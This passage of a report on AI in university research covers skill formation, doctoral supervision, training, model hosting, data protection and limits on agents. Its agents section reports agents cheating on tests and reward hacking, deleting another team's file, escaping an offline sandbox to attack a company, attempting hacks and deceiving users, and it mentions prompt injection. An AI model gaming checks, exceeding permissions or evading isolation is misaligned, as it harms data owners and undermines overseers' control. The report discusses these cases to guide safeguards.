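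In the first experiment, the laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting, so students had to retype their questions and the model's answers. This led Lehmann and colleagues to repeat the experiment with copying allowed. Students then sent an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5. They asked for about three more solutions each, but did not ask for more explanations. They made 42% of their requests for a solution before attempting the exercise.

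The team then pooled the students who had access to the model and estimated how each type of request related to the final score. The table shows the change in questions solved, with standard errors in brackets.

| Each additional request for | Change in final score | Change among students who completed equally many exercises |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | −0.20 (0.11) | −0.31 (0.07) |
| An explanation | 0.00 (0.20) | +0.25 (0.13) |

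Lehmann and colleagues treat the last column as a measure of understanding. By that measure, four requests for explanations corresponded to about one extra question. The requests did not raise the total score, perhaps because asking took time away from later lessons.

This contrast comes from exploratory analysis, and students chose what to ask. The last column has a further problem because it compares students who completed the same number of exercises. A student who gets a model to solve exercises completes more of them, so she is compared with someone who completed as many with less help and was probably a better programmer. Adjusting for the first test is unlikely to remove all of this difference in ability. Castellacci and colleagues rely on this study when they recommend guidance on how students should use AI. Their advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than their summary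 implies.

The students also misjudged their own progress. On a five-point scale, those with the model rated their learning about a third of a point higher than students without it who had improved just as much.

Lehmann and colleagues found more sign of harm in a field study of 113 graduate students on two programming courses at a Dutch university. They estimated each student's reliance on ChatGPT from how closely the student's homework resembled ChatGPT's answers, and used ChatGPT outages to separate the effect of AI from differences between students. They estimated that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's later grades by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, because ten such answers would implausibly lower a grade by 0.6 when the average was 0.95.

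A later experiment found that people who could already program learned less when they used AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and gave a random half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the unassisted programmers had met more errors and had to fix them.

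How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own methods, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a much larger trial, with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%. Lehmann and colleagues note that a version of the tutor that made fewer errors and withheld solutions reduced the harm. The experiments suggest that AI harms learning most when it does the part of the task the learner was meant to practise.

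### How far this carries over to a doctorate

The laboratory sessions lasted less than two hours, whereas a doctoral student has years and can return to a method she did not understand at first. The exercises also had right answers, while she must often decide what question to ask. The Dutch courses are closest to doctoral training because they involved graduate students over several weeks, but they too taught beginners a well-understood skill.

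Some of these differences suggest a greater risk for doctoral students. GPT-3.5 answered questions about one exercise at a time, whereas a current agent can turn a dataset into a finished analysis. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more knowledge with agents, because people learn something by working out what to ask. Lehmann and colleagues argue that understanding matters more than coverage when people have enough time. Doctoral students have that time in principle, but a deadline can lead them to put coverage first.

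Earlier tools also raised fears that researchers would lose skills. Statistical software is a better precedent for AI than calculators are, because it took over a real part of research. Few people now fit a regression by hand, and it is hard to argue that science suffers for it. The precedent shows that researchers can safely lose some skills.

However, researchers using statistical software still had to choose the model, decide what to adjust for and interpret the result, and an AI agent can do all of these. Researchers also rarely have to check a statistical program's arithmetic, so they can manage without being able to reproduce it, but they still have to check an AI's choice of analysis. If AI became as reliable at choosing an analysis as a calculator is at division, researchers would have much less reason to practise making that choice unaided. Until then, the comparison with calculators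 is a weaker argument for giving up judgement than for giving up arithmetic.

Psychological research suggests that some struggle helps people learn. Castellacci and colleagues cite Bjork and Bjork's work on "desirable difficulties", obstacles that slow learners down but help them retain what they learn. Not all difficulties are desirable, however. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers working without AI lost time to details of Python unrelated to the new library, so the researchers added hints. A supervisor could similarly let a student use AI to format her tables while she learns to choose the analysis herself.

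### Supervising a doctoral student

Supervisors have usually judged a student's progress from her chapters and code, which now partly reflect her tools. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance on logic puzzles with AI systematically overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for AI then solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of that gap may be because those who needed help were more likely to ask. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who sees only assisted work can't reliably judge what the student can do alone. He can't rely on her to correct him either, because she may overrate her own learning.

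He can find out more from ten minutes of conversation without a screen. He might ask the Raynaud's student why she adjusted for smoking and what she would expect if she left it out. For the interviews, she could sort ten by hand before seeing a model's version, discuss the differences with him, and then give the model the rest while checking a random sample.

The right time to delegate work to AI probably depends more on skill than on year of study. In an exploratory analysis by Lehmann and colleagues, using the model raised scores by about 2.6 questions among students who began with above-average knowledge, but hardly at all among the others. Requiring students to attempt a task before asking for a solution would address the most common bad habit in those experiments, but Lehmann and colleagues doubt that people will follow voluntary guidelines when a shortcut is always available. Better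 software may help. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a learning environment, run by its developers, in which users of the environment gained more than users of an ordinary chatbot, though each group had fewer than 20 people.

Supervisors need practice as well. Dhokotera, Joubert and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*, gave 30 students and staff at a Swiss public health institute 45 minutes to analyse a simulated dataset. All of them had completed courses in epidemiology and statistics or had equivalent experience. Half used ChatGPT alongside statistical software, and half used ChatGPT alone. Only four people in the first group and one in the second avoided mistakes serious enough to produce wrong results. Staff averaged about 10 points out of 17 and students about 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

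The trial used a 2024 version of ChatGPT. The team recruited too few volunteers to keep a control group working without AI, so the trial could not measure whether AI made people better or worse. It still found that serious errors can get through with a qualified human in the loop and a person responsible for every step.

### Why counting users is a poor test

The easiest way for a university to judge whether its training worked is to count how many people use AI. In *Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching*, Atherton, Descamps and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that institutions have much influence even over that number. In autumn 2025 they surveyed the 572 holders of an American award for scientists who excel in both research and teaching, mostly in physics, chemistry and astronomy, and analysed 90 responses.

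The team combined answers to nine questions into a score for how favourably each respondent saw AI's role in teaching and learning. A one-point rise in the score was associated with five times the odds of using AI in research. The score had almost no correlation with whether the university had launched an AI initiative. Its correlation with encouragement from the university was 0.15, and with encouragement from the department it was 0.47. Respondents were twice as likely to learn about AI from colleagues in their department as from institutional support.

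These figures are limited evidence about the effect of training. The weak correlations are with the score for attitudes, not directly with AI use. It is unsurprising that this score predicted use, because some of the nine questions asked whether people wanted to use AI and felt comfortable doing so. Enthusiasts may also notice encouragement that their colleagues ignore, and an "initiative" could be a year of workshops or just a press release. The study gives universities a reason to work through departments, but it does not show that good training has no effect.

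Even if training greatly increased adoption, that would not show the training was good. *From optional to essential* (Sekgala, Leon and colleagues, 2026) found that 96% of respondents at a social science research centre in Cape Town already used AI, although most rated their own understanding as basic or moderate. Judged by adoption alone, the centre would need almost no more training. People also adopt AI for reasons unrelated to its value. Many of the 457 software engineering researchers surveyed in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) felt pressure to adopt AI.

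Good training may reduce AI use by teaching researchers which tasks to do themselves. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a study in a French school, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to judgement than to amount of use. Pupils aged 13 to 15 solved science problems with a chatbot and were offered prompts, some of them deliberately vague. Those who had attended a two-hour workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, while other pupils accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others.

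The school allocated whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. But pupils' ratings of their attitudes to AI and their awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved, so universities that evaluate training with a questionnaire may not learn how researchers will behave.

### Workshops, colleagues and a consultant

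The Cape Town researchers asked for peer networks, discipline-specific training and workshops built around realistic scenarios. *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* reports one such workshop, a two-day course in which 18 health professionals in Taiwan learned to base an AI-assisted literature review on verified sources. A general course on chatbots would have had little time for this, though historians would need different sources and a different way to check them.

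Some universities teach AI across disciplines. *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026) reports that North Carolina State University has run a one-credit course for graduate students and two-day workshops, which reached more than 330 people. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that takes students from understanding single papers to writing a full literature review. Each of its four modules includes a routine for checking AI's work. Gogovi argues that short sessions cannot build the habits that research requires.

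Feldon and colleagues followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences for two years and found no benefit from introductory boot camps. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, replied on behalf of the Carpentries, which runs two-day computing courses for researchers. Only 48 of the students had attended a boot camp, and the camps had different aims, so averaging the results could hide a gain in writing from one camp if others taught statistics. Word accepted that researchers learn more when the same hours are spread over several weeks, but pointed out that many can't get a longer course or need the skill immediately.

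In a follow-up survey of 530 people who had taken the Carpentries' courses, 77% reported greater confidence in the tools. Building confidence is a reasonable goal when teaching nervous beginners to program, but it is a worse goal for AI training because people can feel that they have learned more than they have.

Colleagues can help each other between courses. A department could hold a monthly meeting where members bring AI outputs that misled them. This would require few resources and address the errors that occur in their own field. It would also give people who decline to use AI a chance to explain why, which workshops on prompting rarely do.

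A third form of support is a specialist whom researchers can consult about their own projects. *AI in Research at UVic* (Khair and Munro, 2026) recommended that the University of Victoria in Canada create a position for an AI Research Consultant in its library, to help people choose tools, write prompts and design workflows. It also proposed structured discussions among peers and a guide to AI tools that is kept up to date. The evidence came from focus groups with 14 researchers in November 2025. Some participants were writing code that they could not have written before, while others lacked the knowledge to check what AI wrote. One participant said that "you still need a coder in the loop".

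The main recommendation was a consultant post in the library, which is unsurprising because librarians ran the groups and asked what the library should do, and all 14 participants already used or studied AI. A consultant can still help by looking at a researcher's data and advising before a mistake reaches a paper. But one person cannot serve a whole university for long, and a consultant who builds the workflow for a researcher may leave them as dependent as a chatbot would. The lasting benefit would come from explaining the choices and having researchers try the next workflow themselves.

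### What evaluations have measured

Few evaluations of AI training for researchers include a comparison group, and the reports from North Carolina State and Taiwan had none. *Research on the optimization of the training system* (Bi, Araily and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a course of four weekly workshops among 160 university teachers in China and Kazakhstan. Half the teachers had to write prompts, check the output and revise it, while the others heard general advice and examples. The first group reported greater readiness afterwards, particularly in designing prompts and judging output. However, timetables and capacity determined who attended which version, the teachers rated themselves, and the training was about teaching, not research.

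Before the Swiss trial began, Dhokotera and colleagues invited all participants to a one-hour introduction to ChatGPT's data analysis features. Those who attended later scored about four points lower, out of 17, than those who didn't. The session probably didn't make anyone worse at statistics. Participants chose whether to attend, and the more confident ones may have stayed away. Comparing volunteers with everyone else can therefore mislead, and it could just as easily have made the training look better than it was.

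No published trial seems to have randomly assigned researchers to AI training or to none, then tested both the quality of their research and what they can still do without AI. Universities are spending money on training with little evidence about which kind works.

### An exercise in data analysis

An exercise can both teach and measure all three skills. Suppose a trainer simulates records for 400 people with Raynaud's syndrome, some of whom take fish oil. Because she generates the data, she knows the oil has no effect. She also makes smokers more likely to have frequent attacks and less likely to take the oil.

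| Patients with frequent attacks | Took fish oil | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 24 of 40 (60%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Non-smokers | 48 of 160 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Everyone | 72 of 200 (36%) | 108 of 200 (54%) |

In the bottom row, fish oil seems to prevent a third of frequent attacks, but the rows above it show no difference. Most of the people taking the oil are non-smokers, who have fewer attacks anyway.

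The student first spends 45 minutes on the raw data without AI. She writes down her plan, her result and what she thinks it means. She should do this in a supervised room, because about a third of the participants in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI despite being told not to.

The student then receives an AI-written analysis in ten numbered steps. Every student gets the same analysis so that the trainer can compare their answers. It contains three errors, but the students are not told how many. It leaves out smoking. It treats 99, the file's code for a missing age, as a real age, which raises the average age. It also describes a p-value as the probability that fish oil does not work, when it is the probability of a difference at least this large if fish oil had no effect. The student marks each step as sound or unsound and gives a reason.

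Next, the trainer hands out the list of errors. The score has to count false alarms as well as errors caught, because a student who flagged all ten steps would catch every error without showing any judgement. A student who flagged smoking, the p-value and one sound step caught two of the three errors and wrongly rejected one of the seven sound steps. She can also compare the list with her first attempt. If she left out smoking there too, she needs a lesson in confounding rather than in prompting.

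In the last part, the trainee analyses a second dataset with a live model, asks it to explain its choices, and documents her checks. A month later, she analyses a third dataset without AI so that the trainer can see whether she has kept the skill, which her assisted work could not show.

The same materials could support the missing trial. A university could train a randomly chosen half of its new doctoral students in October and the rest in December, and test everyone in November. The main obstacle is sample size. Dhokotera and colleagues planned for 36 people in each group to detect a difference of two points, but had 15. Scores also varied more than they had expected, so they would have needed about 70 per group. Several universities could reach that number together if they shared the datasets and the marking scheme, and changed the planted errors each year before the answers spread.

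## Choosing, hosting and supervising AI tools

Even well-trained researchers depend on the tools their university provides. If the university has no AI tool suitable for confidential interviews, training can only teach researchers to keep the interviews out of AI tools, and some researchers on a deadline will use a public chatbot anyway.

Suppose the Raynaud's group asks for a program that sorts interview transcripts by theme. Universities organise approval in different ways, but a complete procedure would look roughly like this:

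| Step | Who decides | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Researcher and supervisor | The task, the data and the people who will use the tool |
| Check of need | Department, with research IT staff | Alternatives considered, including existing tools and doing without |
| Data and security review | Data protection officer and IT security, plus the ethics committee for participants' data | Risk assessment and list of permitted data |
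| Contract | Procurement office and lawyers | Terms on storage, location, price and exit |
| Pilot | Research group and IT staff | Errors on known cases, costs and incidents |
| Approval | A named service owner or an AI board | Register entry with model version, permitted uses and expiry date |
| Monitoring | Service owner | Usage, spending, incidents and new tests after each update |
| Withdrawal | Service owner, after warning users | Reason, date and what happened to the data |

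Checking whether an AI tool is needed is the easiest step to skip. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Delft where more than 80 people, mostly from Dutch universities and computing services, compared their experience of running language models. Some of their users expected a language model to do jobs that older software does better, such as reading scanned documents. The participants receive these requests themselves, though their discussions are not a representative survey.

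The data review takes up much of the staff time. According to Ahmed and colleagues, privacy officers negotiate contracts, assess how suppliers process data and monitor whether they comply, and they may have to repeat this work for each new supplier.

In a pilot, a research group can run an AI program on transcripts it has already coded by hand and count where the two sets of codes differ. A successful pilot does not show that the university can run the program for everyone. FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university, first gave its experimental service to early adopters who knew the models' shortcomings and did not expect the service to work flawlessly. According to *FernUni LLM Experimental Infrastructure (FLEXI)* (2024), opening the service to the whole university would also require an operating plan, rules for keeping and deleting personal data, and a user agreement.

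Approval should cover a particular version of a model. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that platforms use aliases, general names such as "standard model" that staff can redirect to a newer model without breaking anyone's software. This suits most users but could spoil a study. If staff redirected the alias halfway through the Raynaud's project, one model would sort the first thirty interviews and another the rest, perhaps without the group knowing. Researchers need access to a fixed version as well as the alias.

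The university should plan for withdrawal before it signs the contract. Academic Cloud (2025), a service for German universities, had to cut back its shared writing tool after the supplier suddenly changed its pricing. A university that has negotiated a notice period and a way to export its data can handle such a change more easily.

### Public chatbots, contracts and the university's own servers

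A university can leave researchers to use public chatbots, sign an enterprise contract with a supplier, or run open-weight models itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values the model learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

| | Public chatbot, personal account | Enterprise contract | Open-weight model on the university's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
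| Confidentiality | Supplier may keep prompts and train on them | Contract can forbid both, but the text leaves the university | Text can stay inside, if the university secures its servers |
| Cost | Free, or a subscription that researchers often pay themselves | A fee per person or per use | Hardware, electricity and staff, however little people use it |
| Capability | Often the newest models, with usage limits | The newest models | Usually some months behind |
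| Reproducibility | Supplier can change or withdraw the model | The same, perhaps with notice | University can keep the exact version |
| Dependence | On the supplier's current terms | On the supplier at renewal | On chip makers and a few skilled staff |

Choosing an open-weight model over a closed one may mean only a modest loss of capability. The CUNY AI Lab at the City University of New York compared the two kinds in July 2026. The best open-weight model in its comparison scored 91.2 on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the best closed model scored 94.3. On a programming test, the scores were 62.1 and 69.2. The flagship closed models cost $12 to $30 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while the open-weight models cost $0.87 to $4.40. Suppliers have since released stronger models of both kinds, and the Lab acknowledges that no test covers the full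 range of university work.

The Lab buys access to these models from outside hosts instead of running them on its own servers, so it does not have to buy hardware. It can also change hosts without changing models, which makes it less dependent on any one company. However, its users' text still goes to an outside company, so the Lab needs contracts as strict as those for a closed model.

Running its own server is cheaper for a university than paying an outside host only if people use the server heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server costs $100,000 a year, including staff, and that an outside host charges $4 per million output tokens for the same model. The university would have to generate 25 billion tokens a year to break even. With 10,000 users, that is about 6,800 tokens per person every day, or several thousand words. Few people read that much chatbot output in a day, but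 an agent can easily produce it.

The server also has to stay on, because large models can be slow to start. GWDG (2024), a computing centre in Göttingen, needed four Nvidia H100 chips for each model with 70 billion parameters. Starting a model took up to ten minutes, so GWDG kept a copy of each one running permanently to keep response times acceptable.

Two American universities reached different conclusions about hosting. According to Duke OIT's *Duke's AI Tools*, Duke University retired its own model server because very few people needed it. At Purdue University, Karunai Kiri Ragavan, Muthukumar and Ahmad argue that building services from open-source software and hosting them on campus is scalable and cost-effective. Their services support more than 1,000 users, but their research computing centre already had long experience with such software. A university without that experience would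 probably get a result closer to Duke's.

### What university platforms cost and who uses them

Many universities now combine these arrangements on a single website. GWDG's Chat AI, one of the largest examples, offers open-weight models that run on its own machines and closed models from outside suppliers. Kunkel (2025) reports that GWDG's AI services had more than 700,000 users at over 400 institutions, though this figure does not show how many use them regularly.

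GWDG at first subsidised its members' use of external models under a fair-use policy. From 25 May 2026, it capped each organisation's use to make the service sustainable and access fair, according to *Introduction of usage restrictions for external AI models*. A university that relied on the subsidy would have had to find money or change models, so a publicly run platform can also leave its users dependent on somebody else's budget.

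Duke built its platform around a gateway, software that passes requests to different models and records their cost. In the platform's first year, people created more than 750 custom workspaces. More than half of the traffic came from research pipelines and other software connected directly to the gateway, rather than from Duke's chat page. A university that counted only chat users would therefore miss most of the activity on such a platform.

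A platform can also run on little hardware. Nebula, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, has served up to about 35 simultaneous users with two graphics processors. Keeping the staff small is harder. Blablador, a service run by a German research centre, began largely as one person's work, grew to four people and is hiring more, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

Published claims of savings need careful reading. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that individual licences would have cost Boise State University more than $7 million a year, and that three staff built a platform for the whole campus in six months instead. But AWS supplied the platform's cloud services, and the six months covers only building it, not maintaining it. The licence figure also seems to assume that the university would buy a licence for everyone, including people who would hardly use it.

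### Matching data to tools

Approval is of little use to a researcher unless she knows which data it covers. The Institute for Research Software's *GenAI and Data Governance for Researchers* warns that even an approved tool may be unsuitable for personal data, data under export controls, or data that arrived with a confidentiality agreement. A university could sort data into classes and match them to tools like this:

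| Data | Personal chatbot account | Enterprise contract | University's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text, if copyright and licences allow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished drafts and code without personal data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary personal data, such as a survey with job titles | No | After review | After review |
| Sensitive personal data, such as health interviews | No | Only with a risk assessment and ethical approval | Only with a risk assessment and ethical approval |
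| Data under export controls or a confidentiality agreement | No | Only if the rules or agreement permit | Only if the rules or agreement permit |

Using the university's own server for sensitive data still requires review, because storing transcripts on campus does not give everyone there the right to read them.

A list of approved websites is not precise enough to control where text goes, because one website may send it to several places. Users of Chat AI at the University of Duisburg-Essen can choose an open-weight model or one of OpenAI's. If they choose OpenAI, the platform sends their prompts to Microsoft without identifying them. This protects the researcher's identity, but not that of a patient named in a transcript they submit.

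Goethe University Frankfurt's *LLM API Access* tells users to check whether each model runs in Microsoft's European cloud, in Göttingen or at the university itself. A gateway that blocked unsuitable models once a researcher marked her project as confidential would be safer still, and would save her from reading the technical details every time.

### Sixty confidential interviews

The student on the Raynaud's project first needs to check the consent form, because the university's contract with a supplier does not override a promise that only the research team will handle patients' words. The Institute for Research Software advises researchers not to use AI that their original ethical approval didn't cover. To use such a tool, she would have to ask the ethics committee to approve a change, and the committee might require her to contact the patients again. Even using the university's own server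 could break the promise if its administrators can read what she uploads.

Data protection law in Britain and the EU also treats information about a person's health as a special category with stricter rules, and the university would normally have to assess the risks before a model processed it. The law still applies if codes replace names, because data that somebody can link back to a person remain personal. An interview may also identify a patient without naming her, for example if she describes losing her job at the only fish market in a small town.

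Where the transcripts are processed determines who else receives them. Uploading them to any model is processing, and if the model runs on someone else's server, it is also sharing. The student should therefore find out which company runs the model, in which country, and whether the company uses subcontractors.

Next, she needs to know how long anyone keeps the text, which differs considerably between services. Chat AI keeps conversations in the user's browser rather than on its server, and records only the account, the time and the model, according to *Chat AI* (2024). The University of Edinburgh has an agreement under which OpenAI retains no data from the university's platform, but the university stores chats and documents on its own site (University of Edinburgh, 2026).

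A service that stores nothing helps protect confidentiality, but it doesn't keep the record the student needs for her paper, so she has to save the instructions, model version and output herself. These files also contain patients' words, so they belong in the project's secure folder and need the same deletion date as the transcripts.

If no approved tool fits, the student can ask the university to assess one, but she should not upload the transcripts in the meantime. She may be able to do some of the work without real data, for example by developing her instructions and code on invented interviews. Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the originals, are riskier because they may reproduce details of real patients. She could also run a small model on an encrypted, offline laptop if the university agrees.

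She could also sort the interviews by hand. At an hour each, sixty interviews would take less than two working weeks, which might be quicker than getting a new tool approved.

### What changes with agents

An AI agent can delete a folder, send a file to another company or spend the project's budget before anyone sees what it has done, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are text that someone can still reject. A review of an agent therefore has to cover what it can do as well as where the data go.

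Instructions alone are not enough to keep an AI agent from breaking rules. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises, where models cheated by looking up solutions online or reading answers from the testing system. A detailed warning that cheating would mean automatic failure reduced their tendency to cheat to 8.5%, from 33.0% under baseline instructions with no warning. However, eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and the warning made cheating more common in four models. These exercises may be more likely to lead to cheating than a task such as cleaning a dataset, but the result is a good reason to enforce limits with software that the agent cannot change.

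For the Raynaud's group, these limits could be quite simple:

- **Permissions.** The agent has its own account, reads a copy of the data and writes to one folder. It does not use the student's login, which would also open her email.
- **Network.** The agent has no internet access unless a task requires it, and then reaches only listed sites.
- **Spending.** The gateway stops the agent at a fixed sum. An agent that generated two million output tokens an hour at $25 per million would cost $3,000 over a 60-hour weekend.
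- **Approval.** A person confirms any deletion, publication or message to somebody outside the group, which helps only if that person has the time and information to judge the request.

Network limits protect other organisations as well as the group. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found evidence that agents had tried three times to hack providers of public data, including the University of New Mexico and an Australian government health institute. Network limits can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly offline test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Keeping sensitive files out of an agent's environment is therefore much safer than relying on the environment's isolation to protect them.

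Agents can also overload a shared service. Blablador had to limit the rate of requests after its users began using agents, and operators there and at the Dutch computing organisation SURF found that agents and automated tests could create far more load than ordinary users. Without rate limits, one group's badly designed agent could slow the service for a class of 300 students.

Logs record what an AI agent did. In the cases collected in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, agents sometimes deceived their users, but none effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught every case if anyone had applied it. Later agents may be better at hiding what they do, so institutions should store logs where the agent cannot edit them.

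Detailed logs conflict with the privacy that makes university platforms attractive. A record of every command and file could contain patient interviews that Chat AI does not store. One solution is for the university to log the account, cost and network connections, while the research group keeps the full record of the agent's actions with its confidential data. An investigator could then obtain the full record if something went wrong, but IT staff would not routinely read it.

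Existing rules on responsibility mostly suit chatbots. JLU Giessen's *Terms of Use*, for example, make users responsible for what they enter and how they reuse the output. If an agent deletes a colleague's dataset, neither of these caused the damage. A fair division would make the researcher responsible for the task she sets and the access she grants, her supervisor for deciding that she is ready to run an agent, and the service owner for the default limits and the logs. The supplier's contract should cover faults in its product. If the university runs an open-weight model on its own server, there may be no supplier to hold responsible, and Ahmed and colleagues consider the division of liability in such cases unresolved.

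### Why approving "AI" is not enough

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that showed large differences between agents. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which researchers usually call reward hacking. The test runs each model through 25 scenarios several times and averages the share of runs in which it cheated. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

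| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A policy that permits "AI agents" would treat all of these models alike. If the rates carried over to research, an agent using the first model would cheat on about 4 of every 500 tasks, and one using the last would cheat on about 314. Approving a supplier would not be specific enough either, because the 8.0% and 62.8% rates are both for Google models. An approval should name the model and the kind of work, and it should lapse when the supplier replaces the model.

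The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1% on the test, so the models that a university can most easily keep on its own servers were among the less reliable agents. Researchers with confidential data therefore face an awkward choice between keeping it on university servers and using a more reliable agent. The Raynaud's group could use an open-weight model to suggest themes for one transcript at a time, with no access to files, and use agents only for data that may leave the university.

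The percentages are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so a university should not choose one model over another because it scored a couple of points lower. An average can also hide differences between scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but a research group whose work resembled that one scenario could expect it to cheat often.

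Cheating is also hard to detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that tests usually rely on people or language models to recognise it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni places known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is sensible but makes them harder for a university to inspect. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem OpenAI discusses in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

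The cheating score doesn't measure whether a model gives correct answers, protects confidential data or chooses a suitable statistical method. It also doesn't show how models rank on other safety problems. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an agent. An agent that reads thousands of papers from the internet might need that protection more than a low cheating score.

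Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, but it pays for its public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It found that agents cheat, and so did the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's own capability tests. A university should use these results to exclude models that do badly, then test the rest on copies of its own work, with a few planted opportunities to cheat.

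### Why researchers use unapproved tools

One institution at the Delft workshop had counted about 3.5 million requests a month from its network to commercial AI services. Much of this use was not managed by the institution. The figure is not a count of users, since one program can send thousands of requests, but it suggests that a list of approved tools may cover only a small part of researchers' AI use.

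Some unapproved use of AI tools is misconduct. A researcher who puts patients' interviews into a personal chatbot account, knowing that the consent form forbids it, betrays the patients, even if the approval process is slow. But many other researchers use unapproved tools because their requests for approval have gone unanswered, they cannot find the rule, or they need something that the approved tool doesn't do. Ahmed and colleagues describe institutions that lack guidance, where "everybody is doing everything".

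When approval takes too long, researchers may use AI tools without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers submit 200 requests a year and the privacy officer can review 100. After one year, a new request would have to wait another year for review, and a student on a three-year project is unlikely to wait that long. If 120 of the 200 requests are for low-risk uses that fit a pre-approved route, the officer has only 80 to review and can keep up. Such routes, which Ahmed and colleagues call "green lanes", would also give the officer more time for requests that could harm somebody.

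Access should be easy once a tool is approved. The University of Colorado Boulder says it offers ChatGPT through a contract with OpenAI and requires 30 minutes of training first, which is a small obstacle compared with filling in a form and going through three committees. Providing a tool will not by itself end unapproved use. Duke found that people first turned to an interface they already trusted, often a commercial one, and decided to fill the gaps left by commercial tools rather than compete with them.

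If a university punishes every unapproved use of AI, it will mostly catch careless people, while others switch to their phones, where the university can't see what they use. It would do better to let researchers report low-risk use without penalty and count how many report each tool. If twenty people are paying for the same transcription program, that is good evidence that the university should review a program of that kind.

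### Energy as a purchasing criterion

In *Environmental researchers know the impact of AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Sarah Hartley and two colleagues at the University of Exeter describe their study of environmental researchers who use AI. Most of these researchers knew about AI's environmental impact but seldom changed their practice for long. They assigned responsibility to their universities, to colleagues with supposedly larger models, to technology companies or to future governments.

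Some of this is evasion, but researchers do have little control over the electricity used by a model their university bought. The Exeter team recommends that universities measure the impact, make low-impact options the default, and favour suppliers that are open about energy use and emissions. Low-impact defaults may be the most effective of these measures because they don't rely on anyone's conscience. The University of Edinburgh says its platform starts users on Llama 3.3, which is marked with a green leaf, and lets them choose a larger model for harder tasks.

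Running a model locally does not automatically save energy. A server that draws one kilowatt all day and answers 1,000 questions uses 24 watt-hours per question. If it drew two kilowatts and answered 20,000 questions, it would use 2.4 watt-hours per question. A small department with its own mostly idle server could therefore use more energy per question than a department that shares a busy server with ten others, even if the small department runs a smaller model.

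Procurement staff can ask bidders for the energy used per million tokens at a stated level of demand, the source of the electricity and the water used for cooling. A bidder that refuses to answer should score zero on this criterion, so that secrecy is not an advantage. The university should apply the same test to its own servers, where Ahmed and colleagues found that operators did not measure energy consistently. It should also measure total energy use, because a model that needs half as much energy per answer will save nothing if agents request twice as many answers.

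## Designing AI tools with the researchers who use them

A university might approve an AI tool that protects data, costs little and runs on an efficient server, then find that its researchers copy every result into a spreadsheet because they cannot sort the results by date. Human-centred design aims to prevent problems like this.

### Starting from tasks or from values

The main international standard for human-centred design is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO confirmed as current in 2025. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023) reproduces it unchanged. It sets out four linked activities:

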